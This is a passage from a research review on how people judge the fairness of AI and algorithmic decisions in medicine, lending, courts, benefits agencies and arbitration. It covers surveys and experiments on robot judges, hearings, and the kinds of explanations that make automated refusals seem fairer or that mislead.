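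Surveys of actual patients also suggest they want a doctor in charge. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. They generally supported the use of AI but preferred explainable systems and physician-led decisions. The sample was not random, so it may not represent patients in those countries. Patients interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* based their trust in the AI largely on good experiences with health professionals, whom they saw as accountable for its use.

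A doctor's involvement does not always remove people's doubts, however. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a physician. Their average willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 when they read nothing about AI, 3.32 when the physician used it only for administration, 3.16 when the physician used it for diagnosis and 3.15 when the physician used it for treatment. Uniqueness neglect is unlikely to explain the drop for administrative use, which involves no diagnosis. People also rated physicians who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, so mentioning AI may change how patients see the doctor as well as the diagnosis.

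The quality of AI medical advice probably isn't why it puts people off. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes a study in which 300 people read medical advice without knowing its source. They rated the AI's answers as more trustworthy, valid and satisfying than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong, so their trust was poor evidence of accuracy.

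In triage, acceptance also depends on whether the news is good or bad. According to the American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad*, a summary of five experiments, people were less willing to follow an AI than a human when told that their symptoms needed no medical care. This reluctance was weaker when they were told they might need urgent care, and stronger among people who were anxious about their health.

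This resembles the finding that customers were less pleased by an algorithm's approval, but patients have a better reason for caution. A patient who believes a false reassurance may leave a serious illness untreated, which is worse than an unnecessary visit to the doctor after a false alarm. This caution is awkward for health services because automated triage saves doctors' time only if people accept that they can stay at home.

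Longoni and colleagues expect many people to prefer an algorithm to a human for stigmatised conditions such as sexually transmitted diseases. This would fit the finding that debtors felt more stigma when a person contacted them. Longoni and colleagues also suggest that people might choose automated triage when meeting a health worker could expose them to a dangerous infection, as in the COVID-19 pandemic.

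### Rationing and refusals of cover

In diagnosis, the patient and the doctor usually both want a correct answer. Rationing means dividing scarce treatment among people who could all benefit from it. Triage can involve both. Working out how ill each person is resembles diagnosis, but when there are too few beds, someone also has to decide how much weight to give urgency, chance of survival or time spent waiting. A patient could agree that a system had estimated everyone's chance of survival correctly and still think that chance of survival was the wrong basis for choosing who gets the last bed.

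More accurate predictions would not remove that objection, which resembles the dislike of maximising that Dietvorst and Bartels describe. Patients who accept an AI diagnosis may therefore still object to an AI that allocates treatment. Bracic and colleagues' results do not establish whether patients would object, because nobody in their story had to go without care.

An insurer saves money by refusing to pay for treatment, so its interests can conflict with the patient's, as a bank's can with a borrower's. A refusal is accurate if the policy doesn't cover the treatment, but this is little comfort to a patient who needs it. Dietvorst and Bartels asked people how they would react if an algorithm made such decisions, but did not study patients whose claims had been refused.

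Patients might object more strongly to an automated refusal of cover than to an automated diagnosis, because an AI that refuses to cover a prescription overrules a doctor who has already examined them, while a diagnostic AI does the doctor's work. They may feel that their insurer has discarded the individual attention they received. But they might be just as angry if a clerk had refused, since customers in the studies by Yalcin and colleagues were equally unhappy with rejection by a human and by an algorithm.

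The same explanation suggests that patients would have little objection to automated approvals. People who gained a loan or a club membership liked to think they had earned it. Few patients would take pride in an insurer agreeing to pay for their medicine, so they should care less about whether a person made the decision and might value a quick answer more.

### Accuracy and being treated as a case

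Patients seem to worry about being treated as one more case largely because they fear a machine will overlook something about them and give them the wrong care. Resistance disappeared when the care was personalised, and people preferred AI when it was more accurate than a human, which fits Qin and colleagues' theory of capability and personalisation. Accuracy does not explain all of the resistance, though, since AI used for administration also made physicians less appealing.

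In lending, people can object to being treated as a case rather than as an individual, even if the prediction is right. Many of the participants in Binns and colleagues' study who complained about judging someone by strangers' records objected to the method itself, however accurate it was. But some of them also wanted the lender to check a credit score or use a larger sample, which are complaints about accuracy. Most of this evidence is what 19 people said about imaginary cases.

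There is also less evidence in lending that good performance changes people's minds. In the Toronto experiment, people rated the model as less accurate than the analyst after seeing that the two had identical records. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, workers found the algorithm no fairer when they read that the organisation had published benchmarks of its accuracy, but they did not see the benchmarks. Unlike Longoni and colleagues' research in medicine, neither experiment tested a system that clearly outperformed humans.

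A more accurate credit model would approve some borrowers whom the old model refused and refuse some whom it approved. Going by Wang and colleagues' results, the newly approved borrowers would probably call the new model fairer than the old one, and the newly refused would probably call it less fair.

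## How do people judge machines in courts and public agencies?

Courts have more reason than banks to care whether their procedures seem fair, because they need the losing side to respect their rulings, while a bank can do without the goodwill of the people it turns down. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that courts differ from other ways of ordering society because the parties can present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, arguing a case before one would seem pointless, and a hearing should not make its decisions seem any fairer.

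### Robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two vignette experiments with American adults. In September 2020, each of 1,710 people read one of three stories about John Smith, aged 25, who loses his case in all three. In the first, an online retailer refuses to refund his $2,500 camera, which he says arrived with a smudge on the lens, and the dispute goes to arbitration. In the second, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and the court denies him bail, so he has to stay in jail until his trial. In the third, he robs a bank, a frightened teller dies of a heart attack, and he gets the maximum sentence of 15 years for manslaughter.

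Chen and colleagues randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision in each story, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. The descriptions presented both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In the bail story, for example, each could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether a defendant would flee or commit another offence. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Interpretable decisions followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted, while the others were too complex to describe in simple terms.

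Participants then rated how far they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.31. The gap between human and algorithm was somewhat larger in the more serious cases, but these differences could be due to chance:

| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
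|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a camera | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

Participants found even the human arbitrator in the refund case less fair than the algorithm that sentenced John to 15 years. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, though the cases differed in many other ways.

In March 2021 they repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The gap was 0.58 points, and the gains were 0.29 from a hearing and 0.30 from an interpretable decision. Going by the published standard errors, the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about a third in the second. Both are smaller than the average of 0.45 that Zehnle and colleagues found for law and public safety. Every decision went against John, so the results are hard to reconcile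 with *For Me or Against Me?*, in which AI seemed fairer than a human after bad news.

Participants evidently saw some value in a hearing before a machine, though perhaps less than in one before a person. In the first experiment, a hearing raised the human's rating by 0.47 points and the algorithm's by only 0.13. In the second, the increases were 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference between the human and the algorithm is statistically reliable, but both are in the same direction. The experiments probably understate the value of a hearing before either one, because about a fifth of participants later misremembered whether John had had a hearing.

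### Algorithmic offsetting

Since people value hearings and clear decisions, a court could use them to compensate for having an algorithm as the judge. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. Starting from a human judge who holds no hearing and makes an uninterpretable decision, the average effects in the bail experiment work out as follows:

−0.578 (algorithm) + 0.287 (hearing) + 0.295 (interpretable decision) = 0.004

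The losses and gains cancel almost exactly. The published regression results imply roughly these average ratings, if the benefits of a hearing and of a clear decision simply add up:

| | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing, uninterpretable decision | 4.42 | 3.95 |
| Hearing and interpretable decision | 5.12 | 4.43 |

An algorithm with both safeguards does as well as a human with neither. The experiment had about 626 people in each version, so it could have missed a difference of up to about 0.2 points in either direction. Chen and colleagues say the result also covers sentencing, but they tested it only for bail.

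Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that human judges have no irreducible advantage in perceived fairness. This conclusion is too strong, because the human and machine judges in the comparison follow different procedures. When the human judge also holds a hearing and makes a clear decision, the human advantage returns, at about 0.7 points. Offsetting is most relevant where the real alternative is a rushed human decision on paper. A court that lacks the resources to give everyone a hearing before a judge might be able to provide one before a machine, and defendants might find that about as fair as what they get now. Most would presumably still prefer a judge if the court could provide the same hearing before one.

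Offsetting also makes MacCoun's worry more pressing, since a machine can hold any number of hearings at little cost. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a court could hold long hearings that never change the outcome, or give soothing but untrue explanations. Either could raise perceived fairness without making the decisions any fairer.

### Accuracy or voice?

After rating fairness, participants said whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective and how often it made correct decisions. They also said whether John would have felt that he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. Chen and colleagues used the answers about bail in a mediation analysis of the gap between human and algorithm:

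| Belief | Share of the fairness gap it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness (all relevant facts considered) | 27.3% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Voice | 2.0% |

They conclude that "hard" factors such as accuracy matter more than "soft" ones such as being heard. If so, the gap might close or reverse once algorithms have clearly better records than judges. But participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy even after reading that it was very accurate. People in the Toronto loan experiment responded similarly after seeing the model's record for themselves.

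Voice can make both decision-makers seem fairer, as the effect of the hearings suggests, and still explain almost none of the difference between them. John had the same chance of a hearing whoever decided, so replacing the judge with an algorithm could hardly change people's answers about his opportunity to speak. It is also unclear whether thoroughness is a "hard" factor, because people who think that an algorithm overlooked relevant facts may mean that it lacked data, or that it did not consider John as an individual.

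Chen and colleagues could not assign these beliefs at random, so the analysis doesn't prove that the beliefs cause the gap. It assumes that nothing affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings except who decided and how much each person trusts legal authorities. Chen and colleagues call this assumption strong and unverifiable. Participants also rated fairness first, so someone who had just called the algorithm unfair may have rated its accuracy lower to be consistent. Even if the four shares do not overlap, they leave about 30 per cent of the gap unexplained.

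### Jobs and unemployment benefits

A benefits agency makes many more decisions than a court, usually without a hearing. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, an experiment by the research organisation RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 5,000 Americans about a similar case. The state refused benefits to an unemployed person who met all the requirements, after either officials or an AI algorithm flagged the application as possible fraud. Participants also read about a well-qualified job applicant who was not hired after either personnel staff or an algorithm assessed their CV and video interview.

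| Share who thought the process unfair | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | 23.4% | 65.3% |
| Unemployment benefits | 41.5% | 70.0% |

These gaps are much larger than those for robot judges. If opinions follow a bell curve, the gap for the job is about 1.1 standard deviations. This may be partly because the algorithm had to judge qualities such as friendliness from a video, and Lee also found large gaps for this kind of task. Treyger and colleagues also did not say that either decision-maker was accurate, whereas Chen and colleagues described both as excellent.

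The figures for benefits somewhat overstate the gap because everyone read the job story first. Among people who had just read about an algorithm rejecting the job applicant, 74 per cent thought the benefits algorithm unfair, compared with 65 per cent of those who had read about personnel staff. Reading about two human decisions had no similar effect. It is therefore better to compare only people who began with a human decision. Of these, 65 per cent thought the benefits algorithm unfair and 40 per cent thought the human benefits decision unfair, a gap of 25 percentage points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The carry-over from the first story suggests that one bad experience with an algorithm can make the next algorithm seem worse, even when a different organisation runs it.

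The benefits decision was plainly wrong, yet most people who read about officials did not call the process unfair. Participants apparently accepted that officials can make mistakes in a fair process, but took an algorithm's mistake as a sign that the process was faulty. More of them thought that the algorithm would make too many incorrect decisions than thought so of officials (72 per cent against 56), and more thought that its process was not transparent (60 against 46). Similar shares suspected bias (47 against 44). The greater concern about incorrect decisions agrees with the emphasis on accuracy in the mediation analysis by Chen and colleagues.

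### When people distrust the officials

Outside these stories, most people who expressed a view to Treyger and colleagues thought that AI makes less biased decisions than humans. That included 60 per cent of non-Hispanic white participants and 56 per cent of everyone else. White participants also had the larger fairness gap, at 45 percentage points for the job and 31 for benefits, compared with 37 and 25 among the others. People from minorities may have less confidence in human decision-makers, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

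Miller and Keiser (2021) varied the race of the human officials being compared with a machine in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*. They started from a theory that citizens think better of public services when officials share their background. Participants read a made-up news story about a dangerous crossroads, where the local government could either post a police officer or install a red-light camera. A photograph with the story showed either two Black officers or two white ones.

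Black participants were more likely to rate the camera above the police, for both fairness and personal preference, when the officers in the photograph were white. Université Laval's summary of the study, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, reports that 59 per cent of Black participants preferred the camera when the officers were white, and 43 per cent when they were Black. The officers' race made no reliable difference to white participants' ratings. Only 116 of the 394 participants were Black, or about 58 for each photograph, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

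Some of the Black participants' preference for the camera may be a wish to avoid the police rather than a belief that cameras are good at judging drivers. A camera removes the meeting with an officer, and with it the chance of a search. Among Black participants who saw white officers, 36 per cent ranked the likelihood of being searched as one of the two most important factors in judging whether policing is fair, compared with 16 per cent of those who saw Black officers. A program that decided on bail would not help defendants avoid the police, because they would already be in custody.

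Even so, the result shows that the fairness gap depends on which human the machine replaces. It fits the experiments by Claudy and colleagues, in which people switched to AI when they expected a human to be biased against them. Governments can also point out this advantage. In *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?*, researchers presented traffic cameras to a representative American sample as a way to reduce racial bias. This multiplied the odds of supporting cameras by 1.88, which would raise support from 50 to 65 per cent, though the plausible range is 53 to 76 per cent.

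Traffic enforcement also involves unusually simple decisions. Whether a car ran a red light is a question of fact, and few drivers would expect an officer to weigh their character. Sentencing requires a judgement about blame, so even people who distrust judges might not want a machine to do it.

### Where AI helps to decide cases now

Chen and colleagues mention an Estonian plan, which journalists reported in 2019, for a system that would decide claims below €7,000. This is weak evidence that any court now uses such a system, and more recent reports describe AI as an assistant to judges. California judges are testing one, and people with cases before them will not know whether a judge is using it, according to *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026). Britain's Ministry of Justice has begun a pilot in which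 judges can analyse case materials with AI, according to *ИИ будет помогать судьям Великобритании* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

The secrecy in California makes it hard to learn how litigants feel about the assistant. Like the customers Yalcin and colleagues studied, litigants may react as if no machine were involved. If so, the courts could not infer from litigants' trust whether they accept AI.

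Arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs arbitrations, opened what it calls an AI arbitrator to construction disputes between two parties who argue entirely in writing. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. Nobody has to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a process with four steps:

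1. Both parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The system summarises what each has submitted, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

A human arbitrator makes the final decision, so it is not automated, despite the name. How much difference arbitrators make will depend on how often they change the draft.

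The association designed the second step partly to make people feel heard. According to the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, after processing a party's documents, the system displays the question "Did I get it right?" This resembles the hearing before an algorithm in the bail experiment, and may do more for the parties because they can see and correct the system's interpretation. It may not satisfy people who have less choice about arbitration. The association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Two construction companies can agree to use it as equals, but the retailer's terms required John to go to arbitration, and participants rated that procedure the least fair of all.

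There is little evidence about how real users react. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had not issued an award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reports that lawyers found the tool exciting, but many did not want to be the first to use it. The association's own *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. This may be because experience builds trust or because people who already trust AI use it more. The finding is about professionals, not the parties whose disputes AI helps to settle, and the association has a commercial interest in the technology.

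A few people have gone to court over AI in their cases. LaPaglia v. Valve was the first court case on whether an arbitrator who drafts an award with AI has delegated the job. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitration award because of too much reliance on AI. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026), however, reports a ruling that judicial immunity protected a judge from a claim over an order. These cases show that the use of AI gives people a new ground for a challenge, but not how many people object to it, because someone who has lost has a reason to use any argument that might work.

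### Does perceived unfairness lower compliance?

Chen and colleagues warn that people may be less inclined to follow the law if they think robot judges are unfair. They infer this from research by Tyler and others on human police, judges and officials, which found that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. Chen and colleagues' own experiments did not measure compliance, and participants had nothing to obey.

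Even for human authorities, fair treatment can be only weakly linked to compliance. In the Californian survey that MacCoun describes, fair treatment had a coefficient of 0.32 for acceptance of the outcome but only 0.06 for compliance. If the same figures held for machines and the links were causal, the gap in the bail experiment, a third of a standard deviation, would lower acceptance by about a tenth of a standard deviation and compliance by about a fiftieth, a fall in compliance that few courts would notice.

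The figures might not carry over to machines at all. In Lind and Tyler's relational account, an unfair judge makes people feel less valued as members of the group. An unfair program could have the same effect if people think the court chose it because it did not care about them, but it could have hardly any effect if they blame the decision on a technical fault. Machines can also change compliance for reasons besides perceived fairness. For example, a camera that catches every driver who runs a red light gives people a strong reason to stop, even if they think it is very unfair.

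The closest available evidence comes from Treyger and colleagues, who asked people how likely they would be to challenge a decision if it had happened to them. Among those who thought the refusal of benefits unfair, 87 per cent would probably complain or appeal if an algorithm had decided, compared with 80 per cent if officials had. For the job, the figures were 49 and 46 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages compare different groups, because far more people thought the algorithm unfair. Of everyone who read about the benefits decision, 61 per cent thought the process unfair and would probably complain or appeal when an algorithm decided, compared with 33 per cent when officials did.

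If people did what they said they would, an agency that automated its decisions could face nearly twice as many appeals from people who felt unfairly treated. This would mean lower acceptance but not lower compliance, because an appeal is a lawful way to object. Here, an appeal would also have corrected a real mistake. To find out whether automated decisions lower compliance, researchers would need to track what people do afterwards. For example, a court could randomly assign minor cases to a judge or an algorithm and record who pays the fine.

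## Does an explanation make an automated decision seem fairer?

In the bail experiment by Chen and colleagues, making a decision interpretable raised perceived fairness about as much as holding a hearing did. Adding a paragraph of explanation to a letter also costs a public agency much less than a hearing. But explanations range from a stock phrase to the specific fact that decided the case, and they may not all raise perceived fairness equally.

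### One letter in five versions

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared five versions of a local government's letter rejecting a mother's application for daycare. She had applied for a place for her three-year-old daughter at three bilingual centres within walking distance of home.

| Version | What the letter contains besides the refusal |
|---|---|
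| No reason | Nothing |
| Empty reference | A statement that the agency followed the applicable regulations |
| Abstract rule | The rule: offers depend on how many places the chosen centres have, so that children get care near home from the date their parents want |
| Causal reason | The rule, and the fact that the centres she chose are full at the moment |
| Counterfactual | The rule, and what would have changed the result: she could have had an offer if she had chosen bilingual centres further away |

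The causal and counterfactual letters here use the same fact, but the owner of a real system may be able to give only a counterfactual explanation. Machine learning finds correlations among many variables, so the owner may not know which of them caused a refusal. The owner can still change the inputs one at a time to see which changes would have reversed the refusal. Usually several would, so someone has to choose which one to mention.

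The 4,250 participants, from a sample representative of German adults under 70, also read about two other cases. In one, an Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne asks to move to Hamburg to be near his sister. In the other, a business psychology graduate applies for a master's course in psychology. Each participant saw the same kind of explanation in all three cases. Half read letters with an official's signature, and the rest read unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated. All participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings.

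| Version | Gain for a human decision | Gain for an automated decision | Remaining fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | | | 0.58 |
| Empty reference | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Abstract rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Causal reason | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

The gains are in points, compared with a letter that gave no reason. Reasons about the individual case helped both human and automated decisions, but they helped automated ones more, so the gap in perceived fairness shrank by about two thirds. Even just saying that the decision followed regulations made a difference, although any agency would claim that.

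Judging by these figures, an automated decision with a causal reason seemed about 0.6 points fairer than an official's decision with no reason. An agency whose officials never explain their decisions could therefore seem fairer if it automated them and added reasons. Henning and Langenbach point out that German law exempts some automated administrative decisions from the usual duty to give reasons, even though reasons increased perceived fairness most for automated decisions.

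The results varied between the three cases. With individual reasons, there was no reliable fairness gap for the university (0.06 to 0.08 points) or the asylum seeker (0.18 to 0.22), though the data do not rule out a gap of about 0.3 points for the university or 0.4 for the asylum seeker. In the daycare case, a gap of 0.26 points remained with the causal reason and 0.36 with the counterfactual. The counterfactual was less effective, perhaps because a mother who wants a centre within walking distance gains little from learning that she could have had one further away. The abstract rule helped little in the university case. That rule was much longer than the others, and Henning and Langenbach suspect that it gave people too much to read.

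Individual reasons may help machines more because people doubt that a machine has considered the particular case. This would also explain why details about the scoring did not help the algorithm in Newman and colleagues' interview experiment. Those details described a general method, not how the algorithm had assessed any particular interview. But the causal letter also makes the refusal easier to accept, since nobody can offer a place in a full daycare centre. Ratings of the decision and of the applicant's treatment were so closely correlated (0.88) that the experiment can't show which rating the reasons mainly improved.

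The experiment probably tested explanations under favorable conditions. The decisions were simple, and each had one clear reason. Participants had no cause to doubt that reason, and they were observers who had lost nothing themselves. Binns and colleagues used more complicated cases about loans and insurance, and found that the kind of explanation made little difference when each person saw only one kind.

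### Access to the algorithm

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested whether people find a decision more trustworthy when they have access to the algorithm or when the decision is explained. It used two scenarios: a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanations increased trust more than access did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human decision-maker. The effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

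The advantage of explanations is not surprising, since most people cannot read code. But access to the code may still matter to people who never use it, because it lets journalists or experts check the system for them. A 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues again found that explanations increased trust, but this time access mattered too, according to FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

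Giving people an explanation may matter more than what it contains. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) used a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise the public. In two experiments with representative samples of 717 and 1,005 people, every kind of explanation increased trust. In the first, explanations also made people more likely to follow the system's advice. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself. This could explain why the empty reference in the German letters worked, but not why individual reasons worked much better. People receiving advice from the police also have less reason to be suspicious than people whose application the state has just refused.

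### Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

The most accurate systems are sometimes too complex for anyone to explain. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied how much explanations matter to people, using seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants rated how important it was that an AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. In a later experiment on decisions about vaccines, jobs, insurance claims and other matters, people wanted explanations more when the stakes were high and when resources were scarce.

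When people had to choose between accuracy and explainability, however, they leaned towards accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues asked 1,344 Americans to mark their preference on a slider between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable but inaccurate one. The average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 41 per cent of them would have favoured explainability. High stakes, which had also made people want explanations more, moved them slightly further towards accuracy (d = 0.06).

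The instructions described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, and Nussberger and colleagues admit that this wording may have made accuracy more attractive. Participants also knew how accurate each option was, whereas a real applicant has to take a system's accuracy on trust. An explanation is one of the few ways she can check whether the system was right about her.

People may prefer accuracy to explanations most strongly in medicine. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making*, citizens' juries heard about systems in several fields and valued explanations less in healthcare than elsewhere. Jurors argued that explanations could help people improve their prospects and help others find bias. Both arguments apply well to a rejected job applicant, who can rewrite her CV or complain of discrimination, but a patient with an accurate diagnosis can usually begin treatment without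 knowing how the system reached it.

### Explanations that mislead

The main objection to using explanations to close the fairness gap is that an explanation can make a decision seem fairer without reflecting how the system reached it. Such an explanation can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately unjust model. It predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam, which law graduates take to become lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.

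Eighty-three people saw the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw only the candidates' profiles, the predictions and a note that university computer scientists had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics about its accuracy. A third group saw all of this, along with the real exam results of similar candidates and charts of each candidate's grades and other details. The information was correct, but it wrongly suggested that the model used grades.

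Participants in the third group agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the first group did. The first group rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9 out of 7 on average, and the other two groups rated it at 4.8. Ratings of sex bias, overall bias and ethics did not reliably differ. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the sizes of the differences between groups are uncertain. Nobody in any group worked out the model's rule, although it could be stated in one sentence.

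Language models make persuasive explanations much easier to produce. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared charts explaining an AI's decisions with and without accompanying text from a language model. The text made people feel they understood the AI better, and the more this feeling increased, the more they trusted the AI. Both measures were people's own impressions, so they may have trusted the AI more without understanding it better.

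A language model could also explain the same decision to some people better than to others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two equally qualified job applicants, one with a stereotypically white man's name and one with a Black woman's. A system rejects both, but encourages him to try again after filling a particular gap and tells her only that she does not seem to meet the requirements. Both explanations might be accurate, but hers is less informative and less courteous, which neither applicant could discover from their own explanation alone.

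### Explanations that expose unfairness

A clear explanation of an unfair system should make it seem less fair. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested this with 818 people who were not experts in machine learning. Participants saw charts of how features such as age affected a model's decisions, including loan decisions. The better they understood a biased model, the more bias they noticed and the less they trusted it. To confirm that this was cause and effect, the researchers redesigned the charts to make each feature's influence explicit, which helped people detect bias (d = 0.22).

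Reducing the model's actual bias increased trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing only the chart, so that people noticed less of the bias, increased trust by 0.19 standard deviations. A lender could therefore gain almost half as much trust by redesigning its charts as by making its model fairer, probably at much lower cost.

Explanations that reveal bias can also change users' decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions, and those who saw a chart of the AI's bias decided more fairly than those who got AI advice without an explanation or no AI advice. The charts did not reliably reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

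Users may avoid explanations that could reveal discrimination. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as lenders with the help of an AI that predicted who would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who were not white, they were more likely to override its recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these seemed purely financial, which suggests that they did not want to find discrimination they would feel obliged to act on.

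### When an explanation informs and when it reassures

An organisation that rejects people has a reason to want explanations that calm them. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them* bases its advice to businesses on the risk that customers will suspect disrespect or prejudice if they aren't given an acceptable reason. An explanation that informs people should make them more likely to accept sound decisions and to challenge unsound ones. If it makes them more likely to accept both, it only reassures them. An experiment must include unsound decisions to tell whether an explanation informs or only reassures, and Henning and Langenbach's did not.

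Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, did include them. They asked 8,860 British adults to imagine being five different credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision about each, with a payment for every correct answer. Two of the decisions were correct. The other three were mistaken rejections:

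- The algorithm used a record of a debt collection account that the applicant had never had.
- It rejected someone with an income of £180,000 because of a single factor, past debt collection.
- It failed to consider another applicant's income of £280,000.

One group saw an overview of the available data, with the average values for past applicants. Other groups learned which factors the algorithm had used and how much each mattered, and the group with the most detailed explanation also saw the exact rule. A simple measure of how well an explanation informs people is:

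information = share who accept a sound rejection − share who accept an unsound rejection

It would be 100 points if everyone judged both correctly and 0 if they could not tell them apart. In every group, about 94 per cent accepted the sound rejection. The published results give these values:

| What was wrong with the unsound rejection | Overview of the data | Most detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
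| False record about the applicant | 86 | 86 |
| Reliance on a single factor | 71 | 53 |
| Failure to consider income | 45 | 25 |

The most detailed explanation made people worse at spotting the two flaws in the algorithm's reasoning. Yet those who saw it were slightly more confident about challenging mistakes, and 78 per cent of them thought they had enough information, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw only the overview. Belton and colleagues suggest that people may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule rather than whether the rule itself was good. The extra material may also have made the flaws harder to find. The study had no group without an explanation, so the results do not show that people would do better with none.

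More detail made people slightly more likely to challenge the rejection based on a false record. Among those who saw which factors mattered but not the exact rule, 94 per cent challenged it, compared with 92 per cent of those who saw the overview. People could check the record against what they knew about the applicant, but to judge the rule they needed some idea of what a good lender would consider.

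Telling job applicants that AI is unbiased, a claim they cannot check, doesn't always reassure them. Rebecca Baumler and Cameron Piercy surveyed nearly 250 people who had applied for a role in an online exercise and learned whether they got it. According to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, employers who try to convince applicants that AI is unbiased won't be believed and may cause resentment.

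A counterfactual is easier to check, at least for someone who can apply again, but it takes the rule for granted. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far such explanations help people contest decisions, and cites the objection that algorithmic explanations can miss what really made the difference. The mother who received the causal letter could phone the three daycare centres and ask whether they were full, but none of the five letters would help her find out whether families who applied after her had got places.

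## Do human involvement and a right to appeal make automated decisions more acceptable?

The mother in the German experiment would need someone at the agency to find out whether families who applied after her had got daycare places. An official could check every refusal before the letters go out, or only those that parents appeal against. Checking every refusal would also cover families who never complain, but it would leave the official less time for each one.

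### Degrees of human involvement

*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Algorithmic decisions about employees and applicants were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust and less interest in working for the organisation, though these reactions depended on the type of interaction and the extent of the decision.

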